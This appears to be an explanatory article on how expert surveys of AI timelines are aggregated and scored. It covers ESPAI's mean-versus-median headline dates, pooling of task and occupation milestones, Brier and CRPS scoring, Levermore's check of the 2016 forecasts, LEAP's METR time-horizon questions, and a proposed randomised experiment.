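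ESPAI's 2047 is the year when a mean curve reaches 50%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls it a "median estimate", which makes it easy to mistake for the middle researcher's answer. The Forecasting Research Institute does report the answer of the median expert on its panel. So even if the two surveys asked about the same milestone, their headline dates could differ just because they combine answers differently.

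### The geometric mean of odds

Some researchers on forecasting recommend averaging odds instead of probabilities. A probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), so 90% is 9 and 10% is 1/9. For n people, the geometric mean of the odds is

group odds = (odds of person 1 × odds of person 2 × … × odds of person n)^(1/n)

In 2035, Nadia and Tom's odds are 9 and 1/9. The product is 1, its square root is 1, and the group's probability is 50%, the same as from averaging their probabilities. In 2050, their odds are 99 and 1/3. The product is 33, its square root is 5.7, and the group's probability is 85%, compared with 62% from averaging.

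The geometric mean of the odds is sensitive to differences near 0% and 100% that barely change an ordinary average. In Adamczewski's example, one person says 10% and another says 1%. If the second person changes their answer to 0.1%, the ordinary average falls only from 5.5% to about 5%, but the geometric mean of the odds falls from 3.2% to 1%. That is an improvement if the second person has good reason to be ten times as doubtful, but not if they are just overconfident.

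The method doesn't work for ESPAI because many researchers answered exactly 0% or 100%, including at least half of those asked in the fixed-years form about FAOL within 10 years. A probability of 0% has odds of zero, so one such answer makes the whole product zero, whatever hundreds of other people say. An answer of 100% has infinite odds and makes the product infinite. If both answers occur for the same year, the result is undefined.

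Fitted curves can also cause problems when nobody typed an extreme answer, because a curve's values far from a person's median can be so close to 0% or 100% that a computer rounds them to those values. Computers store tiny numbers more precisely than numbers just below 1, so they round a very high probability to 100% sooner than they round an equally extreme low one to 0%. Adamczewski calls this an "unfair advantage" for high probabilities.

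One remedy is to replace every probability beyond some limit with the limit itself. But the choice of limit then strongly affects the result. Suppose nine people say 50% and one says 0%.

| Rule | Group probability |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary average | 45% |
| Geometric mean of odds, nothing below 10% | 45% |
| Geometric mean of odds, nothing below 1% | 39% |
| Geometric mean of odds, nothing below 0.01% | 28% |

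On the real ESPAI data, Adamczewski finds that the ordinary average gives roughly the same results as the geometric mean with limits of about 10% and 90%. He considers such limits extreme, since half the respondents had to give dates for exactly those probabilities. He chose the median for his own analysis, but has "very low" confidence that this is an improvement. He likes it mainly because it gives the same curve whether he takes the median of the probabilities or of the dates.

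### From 2047 to 2073

Adamczewski's preferred curve uses his flexible distributions, takes the median, and pools answers about tasks with answers about occupations. Here it is next to his reconstruction of the original analysis.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks (HLMI), gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations (FAOL), gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
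| Tasks and occupations, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Grace and colleagues published 2116 for the 50% year for occupations, slightly later than his 2110.)

Of the three changes, pooling tasks and occupations is the one that moves the 50% year from 2047 to 2073. The flexible curves hardly matter. According to Adamczewski, his methods give 50% years very similar to the original ones if he keeps tasks and occupations apart.

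The new curve reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than both the task and occupation curves, because it uses the median. The median reaches 80% once half of the researchers give a probability of at least 80%, whereas the mean can't reach it while more than a fifth of them still give a probability close to 0%. Pooling can't explain the early date, because an average of the two curves would lie between them and reach 80% somewhere between 2110 and 2843.

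We can estimate the effect of pooling without the median by joining the published points for each milestone with straight lines and averaging the two resulting curves.

| By | Pooled mean (estimated) | Pooled median (Adamczewski) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2048 | 34% | 20% |
| 2073 | 47% | 50% |
| 2103 | 62% | 80% |

The mean and the median nearly agree in the middle of the curve but differ by 14 to 18 points at the ends. From the same answers, the mean gives a one-in-three chance of advanced AI before 2048, and the median gives one in five.

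The pooled date also depends on how much weight each milestone gets. More than twice as many researchers answered the HLMI question (1,714) as the FAOL question (774). Adamczewski gives the milestones equal weight by resampling the FAOL answers. If each person counted equally instead, HLMI would have 69% of the weight, and the estimated pooled mean would reach 50% about twelve years earlier, in the late 2060s.

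Adamczewski also changed the shading around the curve. The original charts show a 95% confidence interval for the mean, which is narrow because the sample is large. It shows how precisely the survey measured the average, but a casual reader could think that 95% of the researchers' curves fall inside it. A band containing 95% of their curves would cover almost the whole chart, so he shaded the middle half of the curves. For 2048, the shaded band runs from a 1% chance to a 60% chance, and for 2103 from 25% to 100%.

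### Should a survey pool answers that depend on the wording?

Adamczewski argues for pooling tasks with occupations mainly because of how people use the results. He expects a single number to spread whatever the surveyors do, and if they publish two, readers can pick the one that suits them. He checked 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey. Only seven gave a result for HLMI or FAOL, which is a small sample, but six of those gave only HLMI and the other gave both.

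Unnamed "purists", as he calls them, might object that expert opinion on these dates is undefined or unstable. Suppose a researcher would say 2043 if asked for a date, but would give probabilities that put her median at 2063. She may have no settled belief for the survey to measure, and the midpoint, 2053, would match neither answer. Grace and colleagues partly support this view. They write that large effects from seemingly unimportant changes in wording suggest that even combined answers are not an accurate guide. They also note that averages of many noisy predictions can be fairly accurate in other settings.

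Nobody in the group holds the average of Nadia's and Tom's views either, so that alone can't be a reason to reject pooling across wordings. But AI researchers are a definite population, so another random sample of them would give about the same average. Because there is no such population of wordings, the headline figure could move by years if AI Impacts added a third way of asking, even if no researcher changed their mind.

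Averaging helps most when some errors are too early and others too late. If the true wait for HLMI were 17 years, the pooled 24 would be seven years out, and if it were 34, the pooled figure would be ten years out. Relying on the wrong form would put the estimate 17 years out in either case. So pooling the forms is a reasonable hedge for someone who doesn't know which is better. Grace and colleagues say in their 2024 preprint that they don't know. But if both forms give dates that are too late, or both too early, the pooled date is worse than the better of the two.

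Adamczewski argues that the original analysis was inconsistent because it kept answers about tasks (HLMI) and occupations (FAOL) separate but combined fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers. If answers that depend on wording should stay separate, he says, then the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers should too. But the two cases can be treated differently because fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions ask for points on the same curve, so any gap between them must come from an error, while respondents may think of tasks and occupations as two different milestones. If HLMI arrived in 2047 and FAOL in 2116, a pooled date of 2073 would match neither.

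People can also read a pooled headline figure selectively. A forum post about the reanalysis is titled *Experts’ AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*, which is fair for readers who had heard only 2047, but someone who had heard only 2116 could use the same curve to claim that experts' timelines are shorter than reported.

AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* recommends Adamczewski's report, and he says AI Impacts plans to use his code in later rounds. But for the 2024 round, Portfolio still gives separate years for tasks and occupations. The 2023 answers and the code are public, so readers who distrust a pooled curve can draw a separate curve for each combination of milestone and question form.

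## Which form of question gives more accurate forecasts?

Nobody knows yet. In their 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues write that they "do not know if one framing is more accurate than the other". They leave that sentence out of the main text of the 2025 journal version, but report no test there that would answer the question. The experiments with almanac questions slightly favoured fixed values, but they were about quantities people could look up.

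To test which form gives more accurate AI dates, an analyst needs milestones that AI has already met or missed, so HLMI can't be used. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The analyst also needs a rule for deciding whether AI has met a milestone. ESPAI asks when its shorter-range tasks will be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do them within a year if it chose to. If none of those labs tries a task, the analyst has no evidence of whether it was feasible.

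### Scoring a probability and scoring a curve

The Brier score suits fixed-years answers. It is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if AI met the milestone by the deadline and 0 if it didn't:

B = (p − o)²

Analysts average this over many forecasts, and lower is better. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

In ESPAI's 2016 round, respondents forecast when AI would be able to write a song good enough for the top forty. The median respondent asked for dates gave a 50% chance within 10 years, while the median respondent asked for probabilities gave a 27.5% chance within 10 years. If AI met the milestone in that time, the squared error is 0.25 for the 50% forecast and 0.53 for the 27.5% forecast. If it didn't, the errors are 0.25 and 0.08.

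Forecasters do best under this rule, on average, if they report what they believe. Someone who believes 30% and answers 30% can expect a score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09, or 0.21. If she answers 10% or 50% instead, she can expect a worse score of 0.25.

A Brier score judges a forecaster's curve at a single deadline. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the Brier scores for all possible deadlines:

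CRPS = ∫ [F(t) − H(t)]² dt

Here F(t) is the cumulative probability, and H(t) is 0 until the milestone arrives and 1 from then on. Suppose a forecaster gives 25% to each of the next four years, and the milestone arrives in the second. Checking her curve once a year gives:

| By the end of year | Her cumulative probability | Outcome | Squared difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25% | 0 | 0.0625 |
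| 2 | 50% | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 75% | 1 | 0.0625 |
| 4 | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.375 |

Her score is 0.375 years. A forecaster who was certain of the fourth year would score 2 years, the size of his error. So an analyst can score a single-date answer the same way, but only by treating it as a certainty, which would be harsh on someone like Ruth.

If a milestone hasn't arrived yet, the analyst can stop adding at today's date. She should do this for every milestone on her list, including those still outstanding. The milestones that have arrived are mostly the ones that came early, so scoring only those would favour whichever form of question gives earlier dates.

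The CRPS requires a full probability curve, so an analyst would have to fit curves to both halves of ESPAI's sample by the same method, then check that the same form of question scores better when the curves are fitted by another method.

### The 2016 forecasts after six and a half years

In February 2023, Patrick Levermore of the research organisation Rethink Priorities scored ESPAI's 2016 median answers for 32 narrow tasks in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*. He scored only the fixed-probabilities form, because the earliest deadline in the fixed-years form was ten years after the survey and had not yet passed.

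Six and a half years had passed since the survey. A milestone counted as "feasible" if a lab could meet it within a year, so he compared the forecasts for 5.5 years with what AI developers had publicly done by 6.5 years. He judged that AI had met 10 of the 32 milestones, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15. The experts' answers implied about nine. AI had moved faster than forecast in text generation and coding, and slower in game playing and robotics.

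The respondents had named dates for 10%, 50% and 90% probabilities, but these seldom fell at exactly 5.5 years, so Levermore rounded the probability at 5.5 years down to the nearest of the three. If the median dates were 3 years for 10% and 10 years for 50%, he used 10%, where a straight line between the two points would give 24%. He rounded anything below 10% up to 10%. As a result, he used a forecast of 10% for 24 tasks, 50% for seven and 90% for one.

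He then scored altered versions of the forecasts for comparison. The last two rows here are extra benchmarks, calculated from his count of ten milestones met.

| Forecasts | Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| As the experts gave them | 0.19 |
| Every date 1.2 times sooner | 0.21 |
| Every date 1.2 times later | 0.25 |
| Every date 1.5 times sooner | 0.26 |
| Every date 1.5 times later | 0.27 |
| Forecasts shuffled at random among the tasks | 0.31 |
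| 28% for every task | 0.22 |
| 10% for every task | 0.26 |

(The post's summary swaps the 0.26 and 0.27 for the 1.5-fold changes.)

The experts clearly knew something about which tasks would come first, since shuffling their forecasts made the score much worse, though Levermore shuffled them only once. They had a much smaller lead over a forecaster who expected nine successes but had no idea which tasks they would be, scoring 0.19 against 0.22 (lower is better). The rounding probably hid some of their skill. With ten milestones met, a score of 0.19 is possible only if AI had done four or five of the 24 tasks entered at 10%. Forecasts of 10% imply only two or three successes among 24 tasks, but Levermore's rough estimates before rounding add up to about four.

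Later dates got worse scores, but the rounding makes it unsafe to conclude that the fixed-years form, which tends to give later dates, would also have done worse. According to Levermore, most tasks had an answer at the five-year mark. Making five years 1.2 times later gives six, which is past the cut-off of 5.5, so a 50% forecast drops to 10%. With a smooth curve, it would have dropped by only a few points. The version with every date 1.5 times later scores about the same as answering 10% to everything, which is roughly what the rounding turned it into.

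His confidence interval is also too wide to show whether the experts were too optimistic or too pessimistic about the speed of AI progress. If AI had really met seven milestones, they were slightly too optimistic, and if it had met fifteen, they were far too pessimistic.

### What has happened to the tasks since

The ten-year deadline in the 2016 fixed-years questions passed in the summer of 2026, so analysts can now compare the two forms on the same tasks and the same date. Those who allow labs an extra year, as Levermore does, would need to wait until the summer of 2027 before counting a task as missed.

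The gap between the forms may be smaller for these tasks than for HLMI. Levermore looked at ten tasks for which both halves had given an answer about ten years. The fixed-years half gave later answers on five, including transcribing speech and the top-forty song, equal answers on three and earlier answers on two. He therefore disputes AI Impacts' statement that fixed-years answers are consistently later. Ten tasks are too few to settle the disagreement. If each form were equally likely to give the later answer, the fixed-years half would still be later on at least five of the seven untied tasks almost a quarter of the time.

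Later rounds of the survey provide a rough check on the 2016 forecasts. According to Grace and colleagues, respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than those in 2016 for 15 of 18 tasks and earlier dates for only three, even though the forecast for HLMI moved earlier over the same years. But the survey kept all the old tasks, whether or not its authors thought AI had already done them, so some respondents may have given future dates for tasks AI had already done, or interpreted the tasks more strictly than earlier respondents did.

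The 2023 round added tasks more relevant to current systems. Grace and colleagues report at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing site from scratch, and the same chance that it could download and fine-tune a language model without help. Measurements from 2026 suggest that coding tasks like these are not arriving later than forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in May, METR credited a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert about three hours. However, METR's tasks differ from ESPAI's, and a few early arrivals wouldn't discredit a forecast, since half of all milestones should arrive before their 50% date.

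Mathematics may provide a harsher test. The 2023 respondents put theorems publishable in top journals 22 years away, and the solution of a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, 27 years away. These were the most distant forecasts for any of the 39 tasks. If mathematicians accept AI proofs of that standard before 2030, the combined forecasts will have been at least fifteen years too late. The form of question that produced earlier dates would then score better, even if it were no better at drawing out what researchers know.

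### When everybody is too slow

Forecasters' general optimism or pessimism about AI can determine which form appears more accurate. For example, ten tasks might each get the same answers as the top-forty song, with one form giving a 50% chance by the deadline and the other giving 27.5%.

| Tasks met by the deadline | Brier score at 50% (fixed-probabilities) | Brier score at 27.5% (fixed-years) |
| --- | --- | --- |
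| 2 of 10 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 4 of 10 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The fixed-years form is more accurate if AI meets fewer than 39% of the tasks, and the fixed-probabilities form is more accurate if it meets more. In this example, the result depends only on how fast AI progresses. Suppose researchers believe AI will meet 27.5% of the tasks, but the fixed-probabilities form leads them to give dates earlier than they believe. If AI then meets more than 39%, the error introduced by the form offsets the researchers' underestimate, and the form that misreported their beliefs gets the better score.

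Some signs suggest that ESPAI's respondents as a group expect HLMI too late. Their combined date has moved earlier in every round. Portfolio also reports that the survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its sample. If those researchers expect HLMI sooner and are right, both halves of the sample are too late, and the fixed-probabilities half, which gives earlier dates, will score better for a reason unrelated to the question.

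A fair comparison therefore needs some milestones that came later than expected and some that came earlier. The 2016 tasks may provide both, with robotics and games coming later and text and coding coming earlier. If the fixed-probabilities form did better on coding but worse on robotics, the difference would only reflect its earlier dates. A form that did better on both would have a real advantage.

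Another way to remove general optimism is to rescale the dates. For each form of the question, an analyst could use half of the tasks to find the single scaling factor that gives the best score. She would then apply each form's factor to its dates for the other half and compare the scores. Any remaining difference would come from how well each form separates the tasks that arrive soon from those that arrive late, and from whether its curves have the right width.

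Someone who only wants a date to plan around can reasonably use the form of question that scores better, even if it scores better only because it gives earlier dates, as long as AI keeps advancing faster than forecast. But if researchers' forecasts catch up with the pace of progress, or AI slows down, that form will start to score worse than the others.

### Two forecasts of the same trend

Analysts can check whether forecasters' answers are consistent with each other before the outcomes are known. The LEAP survey of April and May 2026 allows such a check because it included two questions about METR's time horizon, a measure introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025).

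METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then tests an AI model on the same tasks. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR fits a curve to the model's chance of success against the logarithm of the time people need. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. LEAP asked about the stricter 80% horizon, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

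One question asked for the longest horizon any model would reach by the end of 2026. The other asked when a model would reach a horizon of eight hours. If a horizon grows from a to b in a time T at a steady rate, it doubles every T / log₂(b/a). The table uses this formula to calculate doubling times from the medians the Forecasting Research Institute reports, treating a year given without a month as the middle of that year.

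| Group | Horizon by end of 2026 | Year for eight hours | Implied doubling time until end of 2026 | Implied doubling time after that |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 7 months | 2.8 years |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 7 months | 1.3 years |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 8 months | 7.4 years |

The experts' later doubling time would be 2.4 years if they meant the start of 2030, and 3.2 years if they meant the end.

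Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and all three groups gave answers for 2026 close to that trend. AI Futures Project's spring update put the recent doubling time at about four months. At that rate, a horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 would reach eight hours around the end of May 2027, and even at seven months per doubling, it would reach eight hours in September 2027.

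So the experts' two medians are consistent only if progress slows abruptly around the turn of the year. Some of them may expect that, perhaps because of a chip shortage or a deliberate slowdown. They may also doubt that METR will have enough long tasks to measure an eight-hour horizon. But it would be odd for the public to expect a much sharper slowdown than superforecasters do, when the two groups nearly agree about 2026. A simpler explanation is that "eight hours" sounds like a full day's work, so people give it the kind of date they would give for AI replacing an employee. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against this reading, because an eight-hour horizon is closer to what a new hire or an outside contractor could do in that time than to a day's work by a professional who knows the job.

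Comparing medians from different questions is less risky here than it was for LEAP's AGI forecast. The longest horizon reached so far can't fall, so if the experts are consistent, their medians from both questions lie on a single median curve, as in the comparison of ESPAI's two halves. Even so, the growth rate between two points on that curve may not match any individual expert's forecast, because the median expert can differ from one date to another.

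The timing of the survey adds some noise. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published the Mythos result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, which doubled the previous record of 1.5 hours. Panelists who answered earlier had only the old record to work from. The new result makes the medians for the end of 2026 look low, but it doesn't show which of the two questions produced more accurate answers.

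The two questions also differ in how far ahead they look, which may explain the mismatch instead of the form. The Institute could test this by asking experts for the longest horizon they expect by the end of 2030. If they answered about eight hours, the form would make no difference and they really would expect a slowdown. If they answered several days, giving a date would have made them much more cautious than giving a task length, which is the opposite of what the ESPAI gap would suggest.

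A 2022 forecasting tournament illustrates the limits of consistency checks. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. It used both forms of question, but for different milestones. The superforecasters' median probabilities that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists were 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. Linear interpolation puts the 50% point at about 2077. Their median date for an "advanced AI" that passes four specified tests was 2060. The fixed-years question again gave the later date, but Bostrom might well want more than those four tests before he agrees, so the form need not be the cause.

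In a follow-up survey, experts from the same tournament gave contradictory answers on a single form. The survey defined transformative AI as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. The experts' median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 16%, but their median probability of such a year by 2100 was only 10%. The median couldn't have fallen if each expert had given the later date at least as high a probability as the earlier one. At least one of the two figures must misstate what the experts believe, but we can't tell which from the answers alone.

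The organisers also tried to reward accuracy on questions that nobody can score for decades. They used reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will answer. This encourages effort, but it can't show which form of question is more accurate, because forecasters who all make the same error are still paid for predicting each other's answers.

### An experiment that could settle it

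To test which form is more accurate, a surveyor would have to assign the form of question at random, as ESPAI does, but ask about many milestones that resolve within a few years. These could include AI milestones in coding, mathematics, robotics and games, and others from outside AI, such as rocket launches and drug approvals. If one form were more accurate only on the AI milestones, the pace of AI progress would be a likely reason.

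The survey should define each milestone as something somebody has publicly done, not something a lab could do. Judges who haven't seen the forecasts would decide whether AI had met it, using rules written in advance. One group of respondents would give the probability that AI will meet the milestone within 6, 12 and 36 months. Another would give the dates by which they think the chance will reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and a third could divide 100% among time periods. The surveyor would fit the same type of curve to all the answers and compare their continuous ranked probability scores (CRPS) up to a common cut-off date, both before and after rescaling the dates.

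The number of milestones matters more than the number of forecasters when judging which form is more accurate. Suppose one form gives 50% for every milestone, the other gives 30%, and half of the milestones arrive by the deadline. The average Brier scores will be 0.25 and 0.29, a difference of 0.04. On a single milestone, the 50% forecast scores better by 0.24 if the milestone arrives and worse by 0.16 if it doesn't. With 39 independent milestones, the number of tasks in the 2023 ESPAI, the average difference would typically vary by 0.03 through chance. With about 100, it would vary by 0.02, and a difference of 0.04 would start to be distinguishable from chance.

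Real milestones aren't independent, because one new model can reach ten of them in a week. The surveyor would therefore need more than 100 milestones, and should start a new batch every few months so that the result doesn't depend on a single burst of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute already surveys its LEAP panel every month and could run the experiment by splitting the panel at random.

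A form of question that gives more accurate forecasts over three years might not do so for HLMI. Levermore says he has found no evidence either way on whether people who forecast well in the short term also forecast well in the long term, and the same doubt applies to forms of question. The experiment could at least show whether one form's advantage grows or shrinks between milestones six months away and those three years away. If the advantage disappeared within three years, there would be little reason to expect it to return in forecasts twenty years ahead.
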